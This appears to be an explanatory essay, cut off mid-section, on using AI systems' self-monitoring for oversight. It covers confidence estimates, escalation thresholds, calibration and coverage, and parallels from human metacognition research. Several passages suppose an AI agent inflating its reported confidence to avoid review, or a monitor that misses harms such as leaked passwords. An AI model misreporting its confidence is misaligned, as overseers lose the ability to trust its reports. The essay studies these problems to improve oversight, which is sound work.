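# Using an AI system's own self-monitoring for oversight

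## What self-monitoring is and how an overseer could use it

Metacognition is a system's monitoring and regulation of its own cognitive processes. The term comes from psychology, where it includes, for example, a student's sense of having learned a page well enough to stop studying it. Many AI systems now do something comparable when they estimate how likely they are to be right, check their own work and revisit steps that look wrong. Developers want these abilities because they improve results. People who work on safety are also interested in them, because a system that detects its own mistakes might give some warning before it does harm.

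### One doubt, two uses

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write patches for 100 programming tasks. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. A second copy of the same model then estimated the probability that each patch worked. One task concerned a search identifier missing from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. Prompted to look for bugs, the second copy found that the patch added the identifier to the data the program fetches but not to the code that shapes the output, so users would never see the identifier. It estimated a 25% chance that the patch would work, and the patch did fail.

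The agent can use that 25% itself. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes one way, tested on simulated household tasks, web shopping and research questions. The agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation to every action it proposes. If the confidence falls below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher, the system discards the action, adds the explanation to the prompt with an instruction to address its concerns, and samples three new attempts. It prefers the action on which confident attempts agree. If that action also scores too low, the agent reloads its full history and repeats the process. Under this scheme, the system would send the OpenLibrary patch back for repair without needing to tell a human. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests similar steps for coding agents, such as checking more files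 or rolling back an edit that raised the agent's uncertainty.

An overseer, meaning the person, institution or separate system responsible for catching unsafe behaviour, can use the same 25% estimate to hold the patch until a human has read it. Stopping or pausing an action and passing the decision to an overseer is called escalation. Kaddour and colleagues also describe sending patches with low estimates to human reviewers and letting the rest go through without review. They warn that this becomes dangerous if the estimates are poor. In the OpenLibrary task, for example, the same model gave the patch 85% when the prompt asked only whether it was correct. That is above a threshold of 80%, so neither a second attempt nor a human review would have followed.

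### Monitoring flows up, control flows down

The standard model of self-monitoring comes from psychology and predates language models. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits a cognitive system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which monitors and adjusts it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level, and control is the flow back down. Control can start, continue or end an action, but it returns no information, so the system needs monitoring as a separate channel. The meta level also holds a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level. For example, a student who studies a word until it seems well enough learned is monitoring their learning, and uses control when they decide to move to the next word.

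In the coding case, writing the patch belongs to the object level, and the 25% estimate and the decision to retry belong to the meta level. The same network does both, so the levels are roles rather than separate components.

Nelson and Narens also describe defective arrangements, such as a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no control over it. An overseer who reads an agent's logs a week later is in that position. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, similarly count an AI system's monitoring as metacognitive only if evaluation or control can use what it tracks. In their notation, a control policy π turns a signal z into an action a. Oversight adds a second policy that takes in the same z and has its own actions, such as pausing the agent or calling a human. The second policy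 attaches at an oversight hook, a point where an overseer can read a signal inside or from a system and act on it. A confidence score that reaches a reviewer only after a patch has gone live is not a hook for that patch.

A self-monitor, in turn, is any component that produces a signal about the system's own state, output or likely success. Present AI systems have several kinds:

- Confidence estimates give the probability that an answer or plan is right, either in words or through the probabilities a model assigns to its own output.
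- Uncertainty about the goal arises when a system cannot tell what its user wants, and it can lead the system to ask or to defer.
- Self-critique is a second pass in which a model rereads its own work and lists faults.
- Internal error signals are patterns in a network's computation that differ between sound and faulty work, whether or not anything appears in the output.
- Introspective reports are a model's statements about its own internal states.
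- Reports of misconduct are a model's admissions that it broke a rule or cheated on a task.

### Where these components come from

A large language model is a neural network with many adjustable values, called weights. Pretraining sets these weights by having the network predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing. That writing includes people expressing doubt and correcting themselves, so a pretrained model can already produce text that does the same.

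Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the task reward), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from software tests, human raters or another model, and what it rewards may differ from what an overseer wants. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it wrote that through reinforcement learning the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", a passage that the essay *System 2 alignment* discusses. OpenAI has not published the full method, but the model probably learned to check its work more often because checking raised the score.

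A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the temporary values it computes for a particular input, change with every word. Researchers read activations with a probe, which is a small classifier. They record activations on many examples, label each example (such as by whether the answer was right or wrong), and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information was present in the network, but the network does not necessarily use it.

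### The case for reuse, and the worry

One attraction of self-monitoring is its low cost. *System 2 alignment* argues that developers will build reviews of plans and actions into their agents anyway, because an agent that wastes a user's money on a bad plan is a poor product. Once an agent has a review step before every action, also checking whether the action breaks a rule or needs human approval adds little expense. An earlier essay, *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, proposed using separate instances of the language model in different roles for these reviews. The best example in *System 2 alignment* is OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which applied the training method behind o1's reasoning to refusing harmful requests. That worked, but OpenAI had to supply a separate reward for obeying its written rules. This is evidence that existing methods can be adapted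 for safety at little cost, but much weaker evidence that a self-monitor built for performance will improve safety without being adapted.

Another attraction of self-monitoring is that an agent may need its own error-checking to finish its work. If so, a fault in the checking will show up as worse results, and the developer will have a commercial reason to fix it. A separate safety monitor can degrade for months before anyone notices, and an operator in a hurry can switch it off without making the product worse.

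Privileged access is information a system has about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which small probes separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer. The model's output probabilities alone did not reveal that difference. An overseer would want to know it because the system should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but look something up or hand the task over when it lacks knowledge.

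Self-initiated stops are already common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about half a million sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight but acknowledges that they may not come at the right moments. Most of them served to get the task done. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to ask for a password or other missing access in 12%. Only 11% of stops were requests for approval before an action.

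That is roughly what one would expect if task reward had shaped the self-monitoring. Such training strengthens self-monitoring only as far as it raises the score, so it wouldn't teach a model to flag harmful acts that don't lower the score. Anthropic's figures can't show whether this is the explanation, because the company also deliberately trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and most coding work offers few opportunities for harm.

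In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues expect that better metacognition, including awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge, would make AI safer and reduce the risk of goals that clash with those of its users. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* agrees that it could catch lapses and drift in a system whose goals are broadly good, but argues that in a system with bad goals, better metacognition "just makes it more consistently misaligned". The second view seems the safer starting point, because self-monitoring compares behaviour with some standard, and the benefit to an overseer depends on whose standard it is.

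### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If c is the reported confidence and Y = 1 means a correct result, a calibrated signal satisfies Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that it takes. For example, 70% of the patches given a 70% estimate should work. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. As Lin and colleagues point out, a signal can pass this test and still be useless. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and reports 35% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a reviewer choose which patch to open.

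Discrimination is how well a signal separates right from wrong cases, or safe from unsafe ones, regardless of the signal's average level. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of real cases caught against the share of other cases flagged by mistake, as the alarm threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Psychologists also use meta-d′, which accounts for how well the person does the underlying task.

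A prompt can improve calibration without improving discrimination. For GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, the bug-hunting prompt cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. But it lowered the estimates for working patches (by 0.11) almost as much as for broken ones (by 0.12), and the AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. A statistical rescaling of the original estimates, with no new prompt, reduced the calibration error to 0.01. An overseer with good records of past outcomes can therefore correct calibration from outside the model. Discrimination is harder to improve, because a rescaling that keeps the estimates in the same order does not change the AUROC.

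Coverage is the range of failures that a self-monitor responds to at all. (Statisticians also use the word for the share of cases that a system answers instead of declining.) Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches and estimates each one's chance of passing the software tests. Twenty of the patches also copy users' passwords into a public file. No test checks for this, so the agent's estimates don't cover it.

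| Estimated chance of passing | Patches | Pass | Fail | Leak passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 |

Calibration is exact, since 760 is 95% of 800 and 20 is 10% of 200. The AUROC is about 0.90, far higher than any in the experiments on real coding agents. Yet an overseer who reads every patch with an estimate below 50% will read 200 patches and find none of the 20 leaks. Low confidence has an AUROC of about 0.40 for detecting leaks, slightly worse than chance, because all the leaks are in high-confidence patches. The calibration and the AUROC of 0.90 would not alert the overseer to this problem, because both depend only on test results.

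An overseer who sees only an agent's confidence at each step of a long task cannot work out the chance that the whole task will succeed without knowing how the errors depend on one another. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step agent whose success at both steps depends on one toss of a fair coin. The agent reports 50% confidence at each step, and both reports are perfectly calibrated because each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying them gives 25% for the whole task, but the true figure is 50% if both steps need heads and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

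### Four questions for each component

1. Is it accurate? This takes in both calibration and discrimination, and the answer can change with the length of the task. Lin and colleagues followed agents built on four models over runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step.

2. Does it cover what matters for safety? A self-monitor may have no access to the relevant part of the system. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) found that the patterns models could monitor in their own activations span a space much smaller than the full space of those activations. Whether the patterns behind unsafe behaviour fall inside the smaller space has to be settled case by case.

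3. Does the system's behaviour depend on it? *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* describes tests in which reasoning models expressed uncertainty while working through a question and then gave a confident final answer anyway. An overseer can still read a signal of this sort. But the argument from dependence no longer applies to it, because the system can do its work equally well if the signal degrades.

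4. Does it stay accurate once overseers use it? As long as a low estimate leads only to a second attempt, an accurate 25% helps the agent to a better patch and a higher score. If it starts to bring delays and rejections, and these count against the agent in later training, the same patch earns more with an estimate of 85%.

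## How human self-monitoring works and what shaped it

Many people would recognise the incentive facing an agent that gets more reward for reporting 85% than for admitting to 25%. A job applicant who admits to serious doubts about their own ability, for example, is less likely to get the job. Evolution, learning and social life shaped people's ability to monitor themselves, and none of these consistently rewards honesty towards an overseer. Psychologists have been measuring this ability for more than a century, so people are the best-studied example of a self-monitor that developed under such pressures.

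### Error signals in the brain

In a common laboratory task, people press a left or right key to match the middle arrow in a row, while the arrows beside it may point the other way. People who answer quickly sometimes press the wrong key. Electrodes on the scalp then pick up a brief negative voltage, the error-related negativity (ERN), which peaks within 100 milliseconds of the press, before anyone has told the person about the mistake. According to *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring*, the signal probably comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes that connects to areas for movement, planning and emotion.

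One early explanation was that the brain compares the response it intended with the one it made. However, a similar wave also follows correct responses, when there is no mismatch to detect, and *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* presents this as the main difficulty for the idea. In 2001 Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the region responds to conflict, which occurs when two incompatible responses are active at once. Their computer models calculate conflict from the product of the two activations. If "left" is at 0.9 and "right" at 0.1, the product is 0.09, and if both are at 0.5 it is 0.25. When someone presses too early, the brain goes on processing the middle arrow, so the correct response becomes active just after the wrong one and conflict rises. The signal then prompts tighter control on later trials. This mechanism doesn't need a record of the right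 answer, but it does need a competing response, so it should produce no signal when a person is wrong and no alternative comes to mind.

Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles offered a different account in 2002, based on reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the signal is a difference between two expectations:

δ = (expected reward after the event) − (expected reward before it)

If a person expects to earn 0.8 points per trial and then presses a key that has nearly always lost, the expectation drops to 0.1, so δ = −0.7. Dopamine-releasing cells deep in the brain pass this signal to the anterior cingulate, which uses it to improve performance. On this account, the signal should come earlier as the person learns. Beginners find out about a mistake only from feedback, so their signal comes after the feedback. Once they have learned which key is right, it comes as soon as they press the wrong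 one. Holroyd and Coles saw this shift in their recordings.

The evidence for the dopamine link is mixed. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* lists studies on both sides and describes how researchers came to see the wave that follows feedback as a response to reward more than to error. It is also uncertain how much people's later behaviour depends on the signal. Both theories predict that a larger ERN goes with adjustments such as slowing down after a mistake, but *Performance Monitoring and Correct Response Significance in Conscientious Individuals* says the relationship remains unclear.

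If Holroyd and Coles's reward-learning account is right, an act that has never led to a bad outcome for the person doing it produces no error signal, however much it harms someone else.

### Measuring how well people know when they are right

Most research on metacognition relies on the confidence that people report, rather than on brain signals like the ERN. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that the AUROC of a person's confidence rises when the task gets easier, even if their self-monitoring has not changed. In the extreme case, someone who guesses at random cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because they are right only by chance. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to allow for the effect of task difficulty.

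The calculation begins with the task itself. Suppose a person must decide which of two faint patterns, S1 or S2, is on a screen. Signal detection theory assumes that each pattern produces an internal response x, which varies randomly from trial to trial. Let the responses to S1 scatter around −1 and those to S2 around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "S2" whenever x is above 0. They will then answer "S2" on 84% of the S2 trials (the hit rate) and on 16% of the S1 trials (the false-alarm rate). Their sensitivity is

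d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. So d′ is the distance between the two patterns as the person experiences them.

If the person then reports high confidence whenever x is more than 1 away from 0, they will do so on 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones, according to calculations by Maniscalco and Lau (2014) in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. This person is an ideal observer, because the confidence rating uses all the evidence that went into the decision.

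To find meta-d′, researchers work backwards from a person's actual confidence ratings to the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. If a second person, B, does the task exactly as well as the first, A, but reports high confidence on 26% of wrong answers, an ideal observer would need a d′ of only 1.4 to produce B's ratings.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in 1,000 trials | 841 | 841 |
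| High confidence when right | 59% | 59% |
| High confidence when wrong | 14% | 26% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| meta-d′ | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| meta-d′/d′ | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Errors made with high confidence | 23 | 41 |

Fleming and Lau call the ratio metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person judges their own answer. Person A's ratio is perfect, yet A still makes 23 errors with high confidence. On those trials the evidence strongly favored the wrong answer, so using it better would not have made A doubt that answer. The ratio also doesn't measure calibration, since A and B could use "high confidence" to mean any percentage.

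People's measured ratios fall on both sides of 1. *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source* reports average ratios of 0.65 and 0.66 for two tasks involving the person's own movements, 0.84 for a visual task and 1.38 for a memory task, with large differences between individuals. A ratio above 1 means the confidence rating drew on information the decision did not use. In the memory task, people may have kept thinking after they answered.

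These numbers should be read with some caution. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures by deliberately corrupting a few per cent of people's confidence ratings. Scores fell on all 17, so the measures do respond to the quality of self-monitoring. But on most of them, the same people's scores agreed poorly from one session to another, so a single score is a weak guide to a person's lasting ability.

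In *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*, Shekhar and Rahnev found across five existing data sets that metacognitive ability was lower when they set a higher threshold for counting a judgment as "confident". They explain this by proposing that the noise in confidence judgments grows with the strength of the evidence. A supervisor who approves only the most confident decisions would then be relying on the noisiest part of the scale.

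### Why confident people are sometimes wrong together

The psychologist Asher Koriat has argued that people cannot directly perceive whether an answer in their memory is correct, so they infer it from cues such as how much comes to mind and how easily. In an experiment he published in 1993, people memorised strings of letters, later tried to recall them, and rated how likely they were to recognise each string. The ratings rose with the number of letters they produced, whether the letters were right or wrong. The ratings were still useful because most of the letters that came to mind were right.

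Familiarity is another such cue. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and then decide, in under a second, whether they could remember an answer or would have to work it out. When familiar numbers appeared with a different operation sign, people tended to decide they could remember the answer, although they had never solved that problem.

Cues like these work as long as the things that come to mind easily are usually true, which isn't the case for some questions. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, and the name comes to them at once. Koriat found that when most people get a general-knowledge question wrong, people are more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. On those questions confidence has an AUROC below 0.5, so an overseer who checked only the hesitant answers would mostly be checking correct ones. Asking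 several people would not help much, because the same cue misleads them all.

### Reasons that people make up afterwards

Overseers often want an explanation as well as a confidence score. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own behaviour. In one demonstration, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they chose on quality, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by picking a plausible cause. If they are right, such explanations don't draw on any privileged access to one's own mind.

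Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that *Telling More Than We Can Know* was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research, yet no active research programme continued it. They presented their own method, choice blindness, as a remedy. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported the original experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected instead.

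Participants pointed out the swap on only 13% of those trials. On most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* summarises comparisons of what people said about real and swapped choices. These found no significant differences in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion, so a listener would have had no obvious way to tell which reasons were invented.

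It is less clear that participants failed to notice the swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, found that people reported 16.9% of swaps at the time. But 37.5% of participants reported at least one swap as it happened, and that share rose to 75% after a general question about problems with the task. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported a detection rate for adolescents of about 10% at the time and 55 to 58% in retrospect.

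In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer-based experiments with 64 participants and measured pupil size, a signal that did not depend on what people chose to say. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice and keep quiet, perhaps because they suspect a computer fault or don't want to challenge the experimenter. Against part of this explanation, Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 study ruled out participants being afraid to speak. The pupil data probably can't establish how many people noticed in that original study, which used faces on real cards and a convincing magic trick. A wider pupil also doesn't prove that a person was aware of the swap. Still, the 13% is better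 read as a rate of reporting than as a rate of noticing.

A fluent false explanation misleads an overseer whether or not the person giving it noticed the swap, but the remedies differ. Questioning will not help if the person never noticed. If they noticed and kept quiet, a direct question may get them to admit it, and a physical measurement may reveal it even when they say nothing.

### When overconfidence pays

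Most people rate themselves too highly. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, built a model to test whether natural selection could favour this error. Two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one makes a claim, that individual gets the resource for free. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one wins. An individual's expected payoff is

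E = p_W(r − c) + p_L(−c) + p_O·r

where p_W, p_L and p_O are the chances of winning a fight, losing a fight and taking the resource unopposed. Each individual sees the rival's strength with a random error of size ε and sees its own strength with a bias k. It makes a claim if it seems to itself to be the stronger. Positive k is overconfidence, negative k is underconfidence, and k = 0 is accurate self-knowledge.

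Overconfidence can be beneficial because a stronger rival sometimes underrates itself or overrates its opponent, and holds back. If this happens with probability q, a weaker individual that claims a resource worth r gains on average when q is greater than c/(r + c), where c is what it loses if the rival fights. If the resource is worth three times that loss, a 25% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to break even.

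In the simplest version of the model, where the error is always +ε or −ε, a fully overconfident population is the only stable outcome once r/c exceeds 3/2. The bias then settles at k = ε, so greater uncertainty about rivals produces greater overconfidence. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mix of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and an unbiased population is possible only if the error is small. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over. If errors are normally distributed, overconfidence is favored above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence below it, and accurate self-knowledge is stable only exactly at the threshold. Overconfidence is an advantage only up to a point, since moderately overconfident individuals outcompete those who always make a claim.

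Selection in Johnson and Fowler's model acts only on behaviour, so the model doesn't show that selection must distort belief. An individual with accurate self-knowledge could follow the rule "claim unless the rival seems stronger by more than k" and behave exactly as an overconfident one would. Johnson and Fowler partly address this by arguing that a simple bias takes less mental effort than working out the risks each time. That is plausible for animals with limited brains, but it is an additional assumption. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) presents a later model in which individuals can also bluff, and treats overconfidence as a form of self-deception that can harm the individual who has it.

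In Johnson and Fowler's model, rivals can't see each other's confidence, so they can't use it to persuade. The biologist Robert Trivers, later with the psychologist William von Hippel, proposed that people deceive themselves mainly to persuade others. Trivers described self-deception as "hiding the truth from yourself to hide it more deeply from others". They argued that people who believe their own exaggerations don't show the nervousness and mental effort that give liars away.

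Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before any conversations, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two of their group. Answering honestly gave them the best chance of a prize. Since half of all participants were in the top two, the average should have been 50%. The control group averaged 57.8%, and the group that expected to persuade others averaged 62.0%.

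That difference is no longer statistically significant if one unusually modest member of the control group is excluded, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. The added confidence also made participants more convincing. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, which raised or lowered their confidence partly by chance. For every extra percentage point of private confidence, the people judging them rated their chances 0.32 points higher. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same links in another experiment, and also found that when participants could gather information about their own performance, they searched in ways that were likely to bring good news.

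This is fairly good evidence that incentives can change confidence itself as well as what people say about it, because the participants stated their beliefs in private and stood to lose money by exaggerating. For an overseer, this is a bigger problem than ordinary lying, because a liar still holds an accurate belief that some measurement might reveal, as pupil measurements did in the choice-blindness experiments. If the incentive has distorted the belief, or the search for evidence behind it, there may be no accurate signal to find. The effect in these experiments was only four to six percentage points, though, and people who scored higher on the test still tended to be more confident.

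### Confidence as a tool for working together

Nicholas Shea and colleagues gave a more hopeful account in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014). They pointed out that a brain can regulate itself without being able to report on itself. For example, people can slow down after a mistake without using words, and perhaps without awareness. They proposed that people also have a form of metacognition they can put into words, and that they have it because it lets them coordinate on shared tasks. If two hunters disagree about where an animal went, they can go with the judgment of whoever is more certain.

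In an experiment by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues (2010), pairs of people judged which of two brief displays contained a faint target, and talked it over when they disagreed. Pairs whose members saw the target about equally well did better together than the better member did alone, but when one member was much worse than the other, the pair did worse than the better member. People seemed to share their confidence as if both were equally good at the task.

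Confidence helps a team only if it rises and falls with accuracy, so a history of cooperation would favour honest reports. Both this account and that of Trivers and von Hippel hold that the reportable signal developed for an audience, but they differ on whether the speaker and the audience wanted the same thing. Humans have often been in both situations, and neither experiment can show which did more to shape the ability. Together they suggest that confidence will be more accurate when speaker and listener both suffer from an error, and more inflated when the speaker gains simply from being believed.

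### What carries over to machines

People depend on their own error signals in everyday activities, yet they still overstate their confidence to others and invent reasons for their behavior. This weakens the argument that an agent's own need to catch errors will keep its self-monitoring honest. That need may protect the signals that guide the agent's actions but not the reports it gives to an overseer.

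The human evidence doesn't justify predicting that AI systems will be overconfident. In Johnson and Fowler's model the direction of the bias depends on r/c, and in the persuasion experiments it depends on a reward for being believed. Training contains such a reward if human raters prefer answers that sound sure, but not if it scores only whether software passes its tests. Predicting a system's bias therefore requires examining the payoffs in its own training. The size of the effect doesn't carry over either, because the experiments offered people one small prize, whereas a model may go through millions of scored attempts.

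Brain research provides even less evidence about AI models. The reward-learning theory of the ERN uses mathematics from machine learning, but a training algorithm can compute the difference between expected and actual reward outside the model, so the finished model need not contain any similar computation.

The methods used to study human self-monitoring apply to AI systems better than the findings do. Researchers can calculate meta-d′ from a system's answers, its confidence and the correct answers, at least for questions with two options, though long agentic tasks rarely take that form. They can also edit a model's earlier answer and test whether it detects the change, as some now do when studying what models can report about their internal states. They can repeat the same case thousands of times while reading the network's activations, which gives a far more detailed view of the system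 than pupil size gives of a person.

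## Confidence estimates and the decision to stop and ask

An overseer can get a confidence estimate from a language model in four main ways. Whether the agent should go ahead or ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. If a question is multiple choice, the probability of each option letter serves as a confidence estimate without extra work. Confidence is harder to estimate when the answer is free text. A model asked for the capital of Australia may split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each wording looks fairly unlikely even though the model would never give a different answer. Many commercial services also don't reveal these probabilities.

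Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, but the answer is generated text, and the way the question is asked can change it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing the scale between 0–20 and 0–100 substantially changed how well models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because models tend to give round numbers.

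An overseer can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced a widely used version, semantic entropy, in 2023. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that two wordings of "Canberra" count as one answer, and then calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If nine agree and one differs, H is about 0.33, and if the ten split evenly among five meanings, it is about 1.61. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the overseer has to pay for ten answers instead of one.

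Finally, researchers can train a probe, or the model itself, to predict whether an answer will be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, from a question alone, their chance of answering it correctly. The estimates were still partly useful on kinds of questions absent from the training, but less well calibrated.

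Only this last method learns from a record of which answers were right. The other three depend on what the model tends to output, so they are accurate only to the extent that those outputs tend to be true.

### When to act and when to ask

Suppose an agent is considering an action that has probability p of being right. A right action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and asking an overseer costs c in delay and attention. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average and asking is worth −c, so the agent should act only if

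pG − (1 − p)L > −c

which rearranges to

p > (L − c)/(G + L)

With G = 1, L = 20 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 19.5/21, or about 0.93. An agent that is 95% likely to be right should act, because acting loses 0.05 on average and asking loses 0.5.

Now suppose the agent reports 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time. It still acts, and the average result is 0.80 − 0.20 × 20 = −3.2. Over 100 such decisions it loses 320. Its reported confidence implied a loss of only 5, and asking every time would have lost 50. Underconfidence does much less harm. An agent that reports 0.80 but is right 95% of the time asks when it should have acted, and loses 0.45 more per decision than if it had acted. The overconfident agent loses 2.7 more per decision than if it had asked, which is six times as much. When errors do a lot of harm, an overseer should prefer an agent whose confidence is somewhat too low to one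 whose confidence is too high by the same amount.

The rule assigns no value to what happens after the agent asks. If the overseer always supplies the right answer and the agent then completes the task, asking is worth G − c. The threshold then rises to 1 − c/(G + L), or about 0.976, so an agent with a confidence of 0.95 should ask. The rule also assumes that the agent can't simply drop the task. If it could do so without penalty, asking would be worthwhile only if it helped to get the task done.

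The threshold also rises with the stakes. If a wrong action loses 1, the agent should act whenever p is above 0.25. If it loses 1,000, p must be above 0.9985. Confidence that high is difficult to check. An agent that is right 99.85% of the time makes about 1.5 errors in 1,000 actions, and one that is right 99.5% of the time makes 5, so an overseer would need a record of several thousand similar actions to tell them apart with much certainty. Overseers rarely have such a record for the actions that could do the most damage.

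### Rare dangers and false alarms

Base rates create a separate problem. The base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the signal. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and only 5% of safe ones. If its scores follow two normal curves of equal width, those figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98, which is excellent. Among 10,000 actions, the results depend heavily on how many are dangerous:

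| Dangerous actions | Correctly flagged | Safe actions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The monitor's error rates are the same in every row, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer has to open about 57 flagged actions to find one that is dangerous. For at least half the flagged actions to be dangerous, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of safe actions, about 55 times fewer than it does now.

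A monitor can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false, if the actions it stops would do enough damage. In the bottom row, counting each review as a loss of 0.5, the 509 reviews add up to a loss of about 255. If each of the nine stopped actions would have lost 20, the monitor prevents a loss of only 180, which is less than the loss from the reviews. If each would have lost 1,000, it prevents a loss of 9,000.

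Sending the flagged actions through a second check also helps. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 8 dangerous actions and 25 safe ones, so about one in four of the remaining alarms would be real. A second copy of the same model is unlikely to make independent mistakes, though, because whatever misled the first copy will often mislead the second.

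### What a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy

The obvious remedy for a model's poor stated confidence is to train it on its own record. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined what such training teaches. The study gave ten small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so that the results would reflect what they could recall.

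Yax and colleagues measured two properties of each model's answers. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is how strongly the model concentrates on one option, whichever it is:

consistency = 1 − H/ln M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. For a question with four options, where A is correct, the two measures can come apart completely:

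| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
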